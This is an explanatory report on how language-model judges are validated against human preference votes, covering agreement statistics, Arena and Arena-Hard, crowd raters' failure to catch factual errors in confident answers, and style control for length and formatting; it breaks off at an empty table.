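# Biased human preference judgments as the validation target for language model judges

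## How are language model judges checked against human preferences?

A language model judge is a language model that grades the answers of other language models. Developers use such judges to compare two versions of a chatbot, check whether a round of training helped, and fill public rankings, because having people read every answer costs too much and takes too long. A judge can grade badly, so researchers test it before they trust it. They usually compare its choices with those of people who read the same answers, and consider the judge better the more often the choices match. Most of the time, those people have no answer key and aren't required to check facts. They pick the answer they like better, and their choice can depend on length, layout or a confident tone as well as correctness.

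### Votes and judges

Some answers can be checked without a judge, such as multiple-choice answers, which can be compared with a key, and computer programs, which can be run against tests. For translations and summaries, researchers long relied on BLEU and ROUGE, two standard metrics that count how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference text written by a person. This method works poorly for open-ended requests. Two good travel posts about Hawaii may have hardly a phrase in common, and a post that copies the wording of a reference may still give the wrong island for a volcano. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) lists correctness, instruction following and reasoning among the qualities that such metrics may miss.

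In a preference vote, a person sees one prompt (the user's request) and two answers, and picks the better answer. The person has no reference answer and is given either no criterion or only a general one. The best-known source of such votes is Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later took the name LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It supplies no prompts or grading rubric, because its founders thought it would be hard to hold so many different people to one rubric and easier to have them compare two answers. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes.

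A language model can be made into a judge with little more than a paragraph of instructions. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) told the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider the helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail of two answers. The model had to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names, write a short explanation, and finish with A, B or C, where C meant a tie. In a second version, the judge grades a single answer from 1 to 10, and two answers can be compared by their grades. A third version adds a reference solution for questions that have one. GPT-4, the strongest judge at the time, often changed its verdict when two similar answers swapped places, so Zheng and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and recorded a tie unless the same answer won both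 times.

Reward models also judge answers, but they learn what a good answer looks like from preference votes. Developers train them on these votes to give each answer a score. As *JudgeBench* (2024) describes, the answer with the higher score counts as the preferred one.

### Agreement on single pairs

The simplest test of a judge is the agreement rate: the share of answer pairs on which two raters, human or model, choose the same answer. Ties complicate it. Suppose a person and a judge both rate 100 pairs, with these (invented) results:

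| | Judge picks A | Judge calls a tie | Judge picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person picks A | 28 | 8 | 4 |
| Person calls a tie | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Person picks B | 4 | 8 | 28 |

If a tie counts as a third option, the two agree on 28 + 6 + 28 pairs, or 62%. If the researcher drops every pair that either of the two called a tie, the same verdicts give agreement on 56 of the remaining 64 pairs, or 87.5%.

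It isn't obvious whether ties should be kept or dropped when measuring agreement. Keeping them penalises a judge for picking a winner between two similar answers, even when the choice matters little. Dropping them lets a judge raise its agreement rate by abstaining on hard pairs, because those pairs are no longer counted. Something close to this appears in the 2023 data. On a sample of about 3,000 Arena votes, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with voters 64% of the time with ties included, and Claude, an early Anthropic model, 53%. Without ties, the rates were 87% and 84%. But the second comparison kept 1,944 votes for GPT-4 and only 1,475 for Claude, which had given inconsistent or tied verdicts far more often.

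Any agreement rate also needs a baseline. Two raters who choose at random among A, B and tie will agree on a third of the pairs, and on half if they choose between A and B only. So 62% and 87.5% are less far apart than they look. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, builds the baseline from how often each rater uses each option:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

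Kappa equals 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the table, chance agreement is about 36% with ties and 50% without them, which gives a kappa of 0.41 with ties and 0.75 without. Correcting for chance therefore does not remove the effect of ties. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, notes that its eight judges differ widely in how often they call ties, and that these differences affect both raw and corrected agreement.

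Whether ties are counted can determine whether a judge meets a reliability threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts a judge as reliable if it has a kappa above 0.6 and an agreement rate above 80% with human annotators. The invented judge passes both tests only if ties are excluded. Papers also differ in how they handle ties. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) keeps them and gives credit for a tie only when both the judge and the reference have one.

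A judge can score consistently without agreeing with people. Tiwari had two small judges score 300 answers three times each and compared their scores with those of nine human raters. One judge gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, yet its scores correlated with the human average at only 0.275. The answers came from a very small and dated model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to stronger systems. The distinction between consistency and agreement with humans does carry over, and it is one reason researchers want an outside standard.

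### From single pairs to a ranking

Developers often care less about single answers than about which model is better overall. To get from votes to a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor one strength score. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1+exp(-(a-b)))

If a = 1.2 and b = 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and A should win 1/(1+exp(-0.8)), or about 69%, of its comparisons with B. A third model with a score of -0.3 should lose to A about 82% of the time, even if no one has compared the two. In practice, a computer starts with the recorded votes and searches for the scores that make them most probable. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predictions. The basic formula uses only who won, so a vote for the correct answer counts the same as a vote for the longer one. Style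 control, a later addition, tries to hold length and formatting constant.

Researchers can apply the same formula to a judge's verdicts to get a second ranking, then compare the two. Rank correlation measures their similarity on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Spearman's version compares each model's position in the two rankings. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Nine models make 36 pairs, so if the rankings disagree on four pairs, tau is (32 − 4)/36, or 0.78.

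A judge's model rankings can correlate highly with voters' rankings even if the judge contradicts the voters on many individual comparisons. Suppose voters prefer model A to model B on 60 of 100 prompts, and a judge reproduces 70% of the votes and reverses the other 30% at random. The judge will prefer A on about 42 of the 60 prompts A won and 12 of the 40 it lost, or 54 in all. A's lead is smaller, but with enough prompts the judge will still rank A above B almost every time. If the same happens across a whole field of models, the rank correlation approaches 1 despite the 30% disagreement.

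A different judge could have the same 70% agreement rate but make all its errors in B's favour, perhaps because B writes longer answers. It would keep B's 40 wins and turn 30 of A's 60 into wins for B, so B would win 70 to 30. The agreement rate cannot distinguish this judge, which reverses the ranking, from the previous one, which preserves it.

Rank correlation helps when many models are compared, but it is a coarse measure when there are few. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a study whose analysis plan was fixed in advance, had five judges decide 4,000 Arena-style battles among nine systems. The median kappa between the judges and the human votes on single battles was 0.217, far below the study's threshold of 0.6. The rankings looked better, with a median tau of 0.778 after excluding the judge that strayed furthest from the votes. Every judge's tau was also within the range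 that purely random errors would produce. According to the study, this does not show that the errors were random, because nine systems are too few for a ranking statistic to tell.

In the same study, two cheap judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, agreed with the human votes more closely than two larger Anthropic models did. The larger models may be worse judges, or they may have noticed things the voters missed. With the votes as the only standard, we can't tell which, because either would lower the larger models' scores.

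Correlation between grades (as opposed to ranks) misses consistent over-grading, since a judge that gives every answer one point too many still correlates perfectly with people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found that 36 of 54 judges correlated with human grades at 0.80 or higher, but only 27 of those also passed a second test, which compared their kappa with the 0.801 that human raters reached with each other.

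### How the practice took hold

The practice of validating judges on votes largely dates from the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, with ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths, coding and the humanities. Six models answered the questions, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as a chat assistant. The voters were 58 people, mostly graduate students, from more than ten universities. The researchers called them experts because they considered them more skilled than average crowd workers. Voters earned $20 for judging 20 questions and could skip up to five. Their instructions were similar to those GPT-4 received as a judge, and they could see a reference solution for some maths and reasoning questions. On-screen instructions told them to use the tie button sparingly. The researchers collected about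 3,000 votes this way and added the sample of Arena votes, which came from 2,114 internet addresses.

| Who is compared | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Two random raters | 33% | 50% |
| GPT-4 and a person, first turn | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, first turn | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person, second turn | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, second turn | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and an Arena voter | 64% | 87% |

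The paper concluded that GPT-4 agrees with people over 80% of the time, the same rate at which people agree with each other, and this conclusion became the standard citation for the method. The data support it only when ties are excluded, which leaves out about a third of the first-turn comparisons. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement is 66%, and both GPT-4 and the human raters would fall well short of the 80% rule of thumb.

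Agreeing with people more often than they agree with each other does not make GPT-4 a better judge than a person. Zheng and colleagues explain why in an appendix. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, a rate of one third, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people. A judge can therefore exceed the human agreement rate just by siding with the majority. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues also computed a ceiling, the agreement between individual voters and the majority vote, which for the first turn was 81% with ties and 90% without. GPT-4 fell 15 points short of this ceiling with ties and came within five points of it without them.

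The average also depends on which models are compared. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were close in strength and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better. A pool that ranges from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B contains many easy pairs, which raise the average. Someone choosing between two nearly equal versions of one chatbot can expect agreement near 70%. Because these figures exclude ties, two raters choosing at random would agree 50% of the time.

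When a voter's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the voter GPT-4's written explanation. Voters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better. That may be true, but fluent explanations may simply have persuaded the voters, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two without known correct answers. The researchers also acknowledge that they combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one measure of helpfulness, so the results don't show how well GPT-4 or the voters judged accuracy.

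LMSYS, the research group that ran Arena, used the result immediately. In June 2023 its *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) put scores assigned by GPT-4 next to the human votes on the public ranking and described those scores as validated by the paper.

The following year, agreement with Arena became a selling point. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark of 500 difficult prompts selected from 200,000 that Arena visitors had submitted. To select them, a language model scored each prompt on qualities such as specificity and required domain knowledge. Every model under test answers all 500 prompts. A judge, by default GPT-4-Turbo, first writes its own answer to each prompt, then compares the model's answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale. The judge compares each pair twice,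 swapping the order of the answers, and a Bradley–Terry calculation turns the resulting 1,000 judgments per model into a score.

LMSYS's first announcement, *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, reported 89.1% agreement with Arena at $25 per model. The later paper's abstract reports a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings for $20. The higher figure comes from a favourable comparison that used only hard English prompts and applied style control to both the votes and the judge. Against Arena's ordinary English ranking of 20 models, Spearman's correlation was 93.2%. Kendall's tau was 80.0%, which means that about 19 of the 190 model pairs were ranked in the opposite order.

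Li and colleagues were wary of rank correlation because it ignores how uncertain each model's rank is. Their alternative gives a pair of models +1 if the benchmark and Arena both separate the two with confidence and agree on the winner, -1 if they confidently disagree, and 0 if either cannot separate them. MT-Bench has a Spearman correlation of 89.9% with Arena but scores 26.6% on this stricter measure, while Arena-Hard scores 90.9%. The stricter measure is an improvement, but it still measures how closely a benchmark matches Arena's votes.

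LMSYS also used this agreement with Arena to choose the judge. With Claude 3 Opus in place of GPT-4-Turbo, Spearman's correlation with Arena fell to 77.0%, and LMSYS concluded that GPT-4-Turbo was the better judge by every measure it used. The group also read cases where the two judges differed and found Claude more lenient towards mistakes in maths and code, which gives the choice some support independent of the Arena votes. Still, those votes are an odd standard for this task. Li and colleagues write that prompts this hard call for expert-level judgment, which they could not afford, but they checked the model judge that replaced the experts against the votes of website visitors. Other groups adopted both the benchmark and the standard. For example, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), which tested panels of several judges, explicitly treats the Arena votes as ground truth.

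Researchers still check judges against human preferences. *JudgeArena* (2026) is a software package that runs MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and similar benchmarks with interchangeable judges. It recommends settings for freely available judges based on their results on human preference datasets, and it offers a way to simulate a model's Arena score without new votes. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call agreement with the intended evaluation policy a central quality criterion for a judge, and note that researchers commonly use human annotations to stand in for that policy. Papers also still cite the 2023 agreement rate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites it in a study of a dental hygiene coach, but notes that it concerns general chat. *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (2026) credits GPT-4 with a correlation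 of around 80% with human preference rankings, which appears to be the agreement rate mislabeled as a correlation.

All of these checks rely on the inference that if votes track quality and the judge tracks votes, then the judge tracks quality. This conclusion can be weak even when both premises are roughly true. Suppose that voters pick the better answer on 80 of 100 pairs and that a judge agrees with them on 85. The judge could be right on as many as 95 pairs, if all 15 disagreements fall on pairs that the voters got wrong. It could also be right on as few as 65, if the disagreements all fall on pairs that the voters got right, because it would then repeat the voters' 20 mistakes and add 15 of its own.

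## Do crowd raters notice factual errors, or do they reward a confident tone?

The voters in the last example misjudged 20 of 100 pairs. If those errors are random, the better model still comes out ahead once there are enough votes, as with a judge's random errors. But if voters tend to overlook false statements that sound authoritative, more votes only make a wrong ranking look more precise. Three research groups tested crowd raters on this in 2023. Their results suggest that paid online workers miss most factual errors, and probably miss a larger share when the answer sounds confident. It is less clear that raters reward a confident tone for its own sake.

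After ChatGPT's release, developers trained small open models on its answers and claimed to come close to its quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built such copies by training GPT-2 and LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens (word fragments) of ChatGPT output. About 70 paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

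Yet the copies did worse on factual questions than the models they started from. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of short questions about Wikipedia topics, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA answered 20% correctly before the imitation training and 15% after it, against 31% for ChatGPT. The training mostly changed style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time. The most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. GPT-4 classed 57% of LLaMA's answers as authoritative in tone before the training and 98% after it. One copy explained a machine-learning algorithm with the same kind of opening, list and closing summary as ChatGPT, but got the substance completely wrong.

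Gudibande and colleagues concluded that such answers easily deceive workers who lack expertise or time, which their data support but don't establish. Nobody checked the facts in the answers that the crowd rated, and the benchmark used different questions. The copies had also become noticeably better at following requests, which the original models often failed to do. The 70% figure also includes ties. A well-informed rater might have given many of the same verdicts. Testing whether raters notice factual errors would require answers already known to contain them.

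### What a factual error costs an answer

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) used answers with deliberate errors. They took 40 questions that need no special training, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 answer each one in twelve ways. Six versions were about 100 words long: one correct, three with factual errors of increasing severity, and two that were factually correct but had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. The other six repeated these variations at about 50 words. Wu and Aji read every answer and edited any that lacked the intended mistakes. Minor factual errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. Major ones were false facts and bad advice. For example, one answer on stress recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

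Wu and Aji paired every version with every other in both orders, which made 5,280 comparisons. The crowd raters were 377 Mechanical Turk workers with success rates of at least 99% on earlier tasks, and they could not submit a verdict in the first 20 seconds. Twenty people whom Wu and Aji call experts judged a sample of 200 comparisons, spending about two minutes on each. They held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not necessarily specialists in the subject. Wu and Aji also used GPT-4 as a judge, and added Claude-1 in case GPT-4 favoured text it had written.

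Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, the chess system, which works much like the Bradley–Terry model. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, with a tie counting as half a win. Subtracting each version's rating from that of the correct 100-word answer gives the price of each flaw in points:

| Flaw | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but half the length | 121 | 133 | 386 | 268 |
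| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 | 67 | 55 |
| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 138 | 276 | 138 |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 | 341 |
| Spelling mistakes | 50 | 24 | 269 | 194 |
| Grammar mistakes | 76 | 54 | 711 | 416 |

Crowd raters penalized a correct answer more for being short than they penalized a long answer for having several major errors. Based on the ratings, the long answer with those errors would have an expected score of about 58% against the short correct one. Experts favored the short correct answer, giving it an expected score of about 69%. The expert ratings are rough because each version appeared in as few as 28 comparisons, so differences of a few dozen points probably mean little.

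Inattention explains part of the crowd's result. The workers declared many ties, and careless votes push all the ratings closer together. But carelessness should shrink the penalties for both brevity and falsehood, so it doesn't explain why the penalty for brevity was nearly twice as large. Some of the planted errors also deserve only a small penalty. One answer in the minor-error category recommends meditation guided by "a professional like John Zen", and a rater who lets that pass loses nothing of value, though it is harder to say the same of the error about coffee.

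The two model judges penalised major errors far more than the crowd did. Unlike the experts, though, both still preferred a fluent answer with several major errors to a correct one in broken English. GPT-4 sometimes chose a long false answer over a short correct one even when it had noted the false answer's errors in its explanation.

Researchers had chosen these mistakes, whereas *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied mistakes that models made on their own. It used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by four language models and some taken from human-written reference texts. One group of crowd workers marked each text for ten kinds of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, overstepping what a chatbot can do, repetition, refusal, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, inconsistency with the request,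 and self-contradiction. Other workers, who never saw that list, scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they found important. Separating the groups mattered because the error markers also gave overall scores, and these followed nearly every kind of error more closely than the other workers' scores did, so a checklist changes what a rater means by quality.

Hosking and his co-authors then asked how well the errors predicted the scores. Their model has the form

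predicted score = b − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

where b is the score of a text without errors, each e is 1 if the markers found that kind of error and 0 if they didn't, and each w is the number of points the error costs. An ordinary regression picks the weights that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. Lasso regression, the version used here, adds a charge proportional to the total size of the weights. A weight has to improve the predictions enough to pay for itself, or it drops to zero. The method therefore leaves a short list of errors that matter for the score.

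Six of the ten kinds of error kept a weight. Refusal had the largest weight, and factual error and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The other four occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, too rarely to support any conclusion about them. Averaged over the five sources of text, the markers found factual errors in about 6% of cases and refusals in about 2%, so rarity can't explain why factual errors had the lower weight.

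This result could mean that raters notice false statements but don't mind them much, or that they don't notice them. We can't tell which from the regression, because the error marks also came from crowd workers. If those workers flagged true statements and missed false ones, the weight is a poor measure of how raters treat real errors. Hosking and colleagues made a better record of which statements were false for their next experiment.

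### How many errors raters find

The experiment varied the tone of the answers. Five models wrote 1,500 new texts, some with an instruction added before the prompt. One instruction told the model to sound authoritative and persuasive, and another told it to be cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic. A third asked for complex technical language, and a fourth for words a child would understand. Raters saw only the resulting text. One group gave overall scores, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each text was.

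An instruction to sound like an expert could also change how many mistakes a model makes. To check, the researchers went through 300 of the texts themselves and marked every type of error in them. They excluded refusals from the comparison, because the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The table shows the percentage of the remaining texts in which each side found a factual error:

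| Hidden instruction | Crowd | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

For texts written without any special instruction, the crowd reported about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did, and for assertive texts about an eleventh. The crowd found the most factual errors in cautious texts and the fewest in assertive ones, while the researchers found the reverse. A developer who chose a style by the crowd's error counts would therefore have picked the one in which the researchers found the most errors. The crowd also marked 8.5% of cautious texts and 2.6% of assertive ones as misrepresenting information from the request, while the researchers marked 14.6% and 19.3%.

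Cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. This helps explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowd raters found more.

The researchers' figures in the table come from a small sample of 300 texts, or about 60 for each of the five conditions. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is roughly two texts, so it is far from certain that the assertive instruction made the models less accurate. The crowd's shortfall was 22 percentage points for assertive texts, 16 for ordinary ones and 5 for cautious ones. By a rough calculation, the gap between 22 and 5 is a little over two standard errors, while the gap between 22 and 16 is less than one. The experiment therefore supports the claim that raters miss more errors in assertive texts than in cautious ones, but leaves open whether they miss more than in ordinary ones. Raters also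 missed most factual errors in ordinary texts, a result well beyond chance.

Two features of the method may have widened the gap between the crowd workers and the researchers. In the study of 900 texts, the researchers collected four sets of marks for each text and kept the most common verdict, so an error that only one of the four workers noticed was not counted. They describe a similar set-up here, and if they combined the marks in the same way, some workers noticed more errors than the table suggests. The researchers also judged the workers against their own marks, which they concede are not strictly unbiased. Still, this could explain the whole gap only if the researchers were wrong about most of the errors they found.

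### Does a confident tone raise the score?

Missing an error in a confident answer is different from liking the answer because it is confident. The best-known figures on whether raters like confidence come from the same experiment, in which the overall quality score had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. The correlation with assertiveness is high for ratings that came from different people.

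A correlation doesn't show what causes what. Raters may score an answer higher because it sounds assertive, or a good answer may sound assertive because it is complete and specific. Something else could also drive both ratings, such as whether the model attempted the task at all. The wording of the question makes the correlation harder to interpret. Workers rated "persuasiveness", described to them as how assertive and persuasive the text was, and one of the three tasks was to write a compelling product description, where being persuasive is the same as being good.

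The hidden instructions offer better evidence of whether tone affects scores, because the researchers set the tone and then observed the scores. The assertive and complex instructions raised the average score slightly, and the cautious instruction produced the lowest scores. But the cautious instruction changed much more than tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given that instruction replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make regular gin. A rater would have good reason to mark that answer down for its content.

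So the case that raters punish timid, unhelpful answers is stronger than the case that they reward confidence. The difference may not matter much in a preference vote, because if raters don't mark a confident answer down for its errors, it gains on an honest one even when they are indifferent to tone.

High scores don't require an assertive voice, either. Texts from Cohere's commercial model Command 52B were less assertive than texts with the same quality score from Meta's open model Llama 2 13B. Hosking and colleagues suspect that RLHF made Llama 2 more assertive than its quality warranted. They call this evidence preliminary because the two models' training is not directly comparable.

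### Why errors get past raters

The most likely explanation is that checking facts takes more effort than noticing tone, which a reader picks up just by reading. To check a claim, the reader has to find a source, read it and compare, and a 100-word answer may contain half a dozen claims. The workers who marked errors in the tone experiment were told to use Wikipedia or Google for this. They earned £0.60 per pair of texts, with no extra pay for finding an error. Median pay came to more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two texts for seven kinds of error. That is perhaps enough time to look up one or two claims.

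Agreement among the markers fits this account. Five workers marked each text in a random subset, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. Anyone can recognize a refusal by reading the text, but workers notice a factual error only if they already know the facts or look them up.

Arena voters are unpaid, so they have no reason to rush, but nobody asks them to check anything either. They also bring their own questions, and someone who asks about her own field may spot an error that a paid rater from outside the field would miss. It is uncertain how much this helps, since people often ask chatbots about things they don't know.

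First impressions probably make matters worse. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included texts that a model had written for a different prompt, so a request to describe one product might come with a description of something else. Workers rated the mismatched text below its partner more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. They were right to mark it as irrelevant, but they also marked it more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory. A mismatched prompt doesn't make a statement false, and the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. They seem to have decided the text was bad and then expected to find errors in it, which psychologists call a halo effect. The check only covers bad first impressions, but if good ones work the same way, raters would credit a polished answer with accuracy they hadn't verified.

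A person's confident manner may be reasonable evidence of knowledge, because people who don't know a subject often hesitate. But a single hidden sentence in a language model's prompt can produce the same manner without adding any knowledge.

If raters noticed errors but gave them little weight, asking about accuracy separately should help. Wu and Aji collected separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, the crowd still rated short correct answers (963) and short answers with several major errors (955) as practically equal. GPT-4's overall verdicts favored long answers with several minor errors over short correct ones (1206 to 1096), but its accuracy verdicts favored the short correct ones (1158 to 993). GPT-4 had apparently detected many of the errors but given length more weight in its overall verdicts. The crowd's problem looks more like a failure to detect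 errors, although these studies did not record which claims the workers looked up, so the role of effort remains an inference.

All of these experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, so the exact error rates apply only to those models. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes in a product description or a how-to guide, but raters wouldn't necessarily catch a larger share of them, since the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. The effort explanation doesn't depend on the model, because looking up a claim takes about as long whoever wrote it.

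People say they care about accuracy. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what 1,396 people said they valued in an AI's answers with how they rated 29,347 answers. The data come from PRISM, a public collection of conversations held with 21 models in late 2023. Before chatting, participants rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. "Factual and informative" averaged 88.7, just behind helpfulness at 89.6 and far ahead of creativity at 69.8. Participants then rated up to four answers to each of their prompts.

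No textual feature that Chen and colleagues measured was more strongly associated with the ratings than length, which the survey hadn't asked about. Length was also the feature most strongly associated with how factual and informative participants found the answer they had chosen, though the association was weak (0.09 on a standardised scale). The researchers measured factuality by the density of numbers and capitalised words, which had almost no relationship with that perception (0.01). Participants who put a high priority on factuality didn't give this measure more weight in their ratings. These results are only weak evidence that participants ignored accuracy, because an answer can be full of names and dates that are all wrong.

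Participants who said they cared more about a quality, including factuality, tended to favour models that other participants had perceived as strong in it. So people do seem to reward what they believe is accurate. PRISM can't show whether perceived accuracy matches actual accuracy, because no one independently checked whether the answers were true. The survey item also combined "factual" with "informative". Longer answers usually contain more information, so a participant who rated one higher on that item may have correctly judged it more informative without considering whether it was factual.

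## How much do length and formatting sway arena votes, and does correcting for them help?

If Arena voters favour long answers, as the PRISM participants seemed to, a developer could raise a model's rank by making it wordier. Arenas try to prevent this by estimating how much length and formatting help an answer and subtracting that effect from each model's score. The votes leave little doubt that longer and more heavily formatted answers win more often, but it is far less certain that the corrected rankings are better than the raw ones.

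### How style control works

By the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked level with much larger models on Arena, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people expected from using them. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control to find out how much of this was due to presentation.

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts a vote only from the gap between two models' scores, a − b. Style control adds four terms that describe the two answers the voter saw:

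P(A beats B) = 1/(1+exp(-(a - b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)))

Here z₁ is the difference in length between the two answers, and z₂, z₃ and z₄ are the differences in headers, bold text and lists. Each weight g measures how strongly the corresponding difference is linked to the vote. If every g is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary one. Fitting the full formula estimates the model scores and the weights together.

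The formula can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because the length of a model's answers varies between prompts. If a model wins more often on prompts where it writes more than usual, its score can't explain the difference, because the score is the same on every prompt, so the length weight goes up. The formula then applies this weight to the usual length of the model's answers. For example, if A beats B in 60% of battles, the gap between them is 0.405 in log-odds. If A's answers are always one unit longer on the z₁ scale, the 2024 length weight of 0.249 accounts for that much of the gap and leaves 0.156. With answers of equal length, A would be expected to win only about 54% of the time.

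LMSYS measured each difference relative to the total:

z = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

A difference of 20 tokens gives a z of 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then rescaled each feature so that one unit equals one standard deviation across battles, which makes the weights comparable. The formula seems better suited to length than to formatting, though. If one answer has no bold text, the other gets the highest possible value before rescaling, whether it has one bold word or thirty.

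### What the 2024 analysis found

LMSYS ran the calculation with length alone, with formatting alone and with both:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A length weight of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer has 28% higher odds of winning, so it would win an otherwise even match 56% of the time. An answer with one standard deviation more lists would win only 51% of the time, and headers and bold text have even smaller effects. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists was more than three times as large. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the larger weight probably reflected the effect of length.

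When LMSYS controlled for both length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to 11th and Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell from sixth to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from sixth to fourth. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with the leader, a version of ChatGPT-4o. LMSYS wrote that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but its table of overall ranks shows the model in sixth place both before and after.

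How far a model moved in the rankings depended on which features were controlled for. Claude 3 Opus rose only two places when controlling for length alone, but eight when controlling for formatting alone. So although length had the strongest influence on votes overall, correcting for it didn't make the biggest difference for every model.

LMSYS warned that the analysis was observational. Step-by-step reasoning makes an answer longer and can also make it better, and the analysis can't separate the effect of length on votes from the effect of quality. The group said it planned randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting alone.

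### What Arena does now

Arena still uses the method. Arena's *FAQ* says the site chose the Bradley–Terry model partly because extra features, such as those for style control, are easy to add. The site has also released its ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, with an example of style-controlled ranking.

In early 2025, Arena's leaderboard still put the raw ranking first. A copy on Hugging Face has the style-controlled rank in a second column, where a preview of Grok-3 drops from first to third. Style control appears to have become the default later, since Arena announced an exception for search models in an August 2025 entry in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Their ranking would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model because style affected votes differently there and Arena wanted to study how.

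In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to correct for two other influences, adding a term for each. It had begun turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and the votes from these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. The correction for position is easy to defend, because no answer is better for being on the left. Correcting for length and formatting is harder to defend, because a longer answer may be more complete and a list may make an answer easier to follow.

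### Formatting and vocabulary in the French arena

The most detailed study of these effects is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which uses votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Visitors compare two anonymous models, as on Arena, and can continue the conversation before they vote. The study analysed 137,293 French-language votes that weren't ties and ranked 116 models. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA, which applies style control to its public ranking by default.

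For each vote, the researchers reconstructed the text that was visible when the person voted. This matters because about 11% of the conversations continued after the vote, and a word count for the whole conversation would have included text that the voter hadn't seen. They then added the differences between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry model in stages. The table shows how much higher the odds of winning were for an answer that had one standard deviation more of each feature:

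| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
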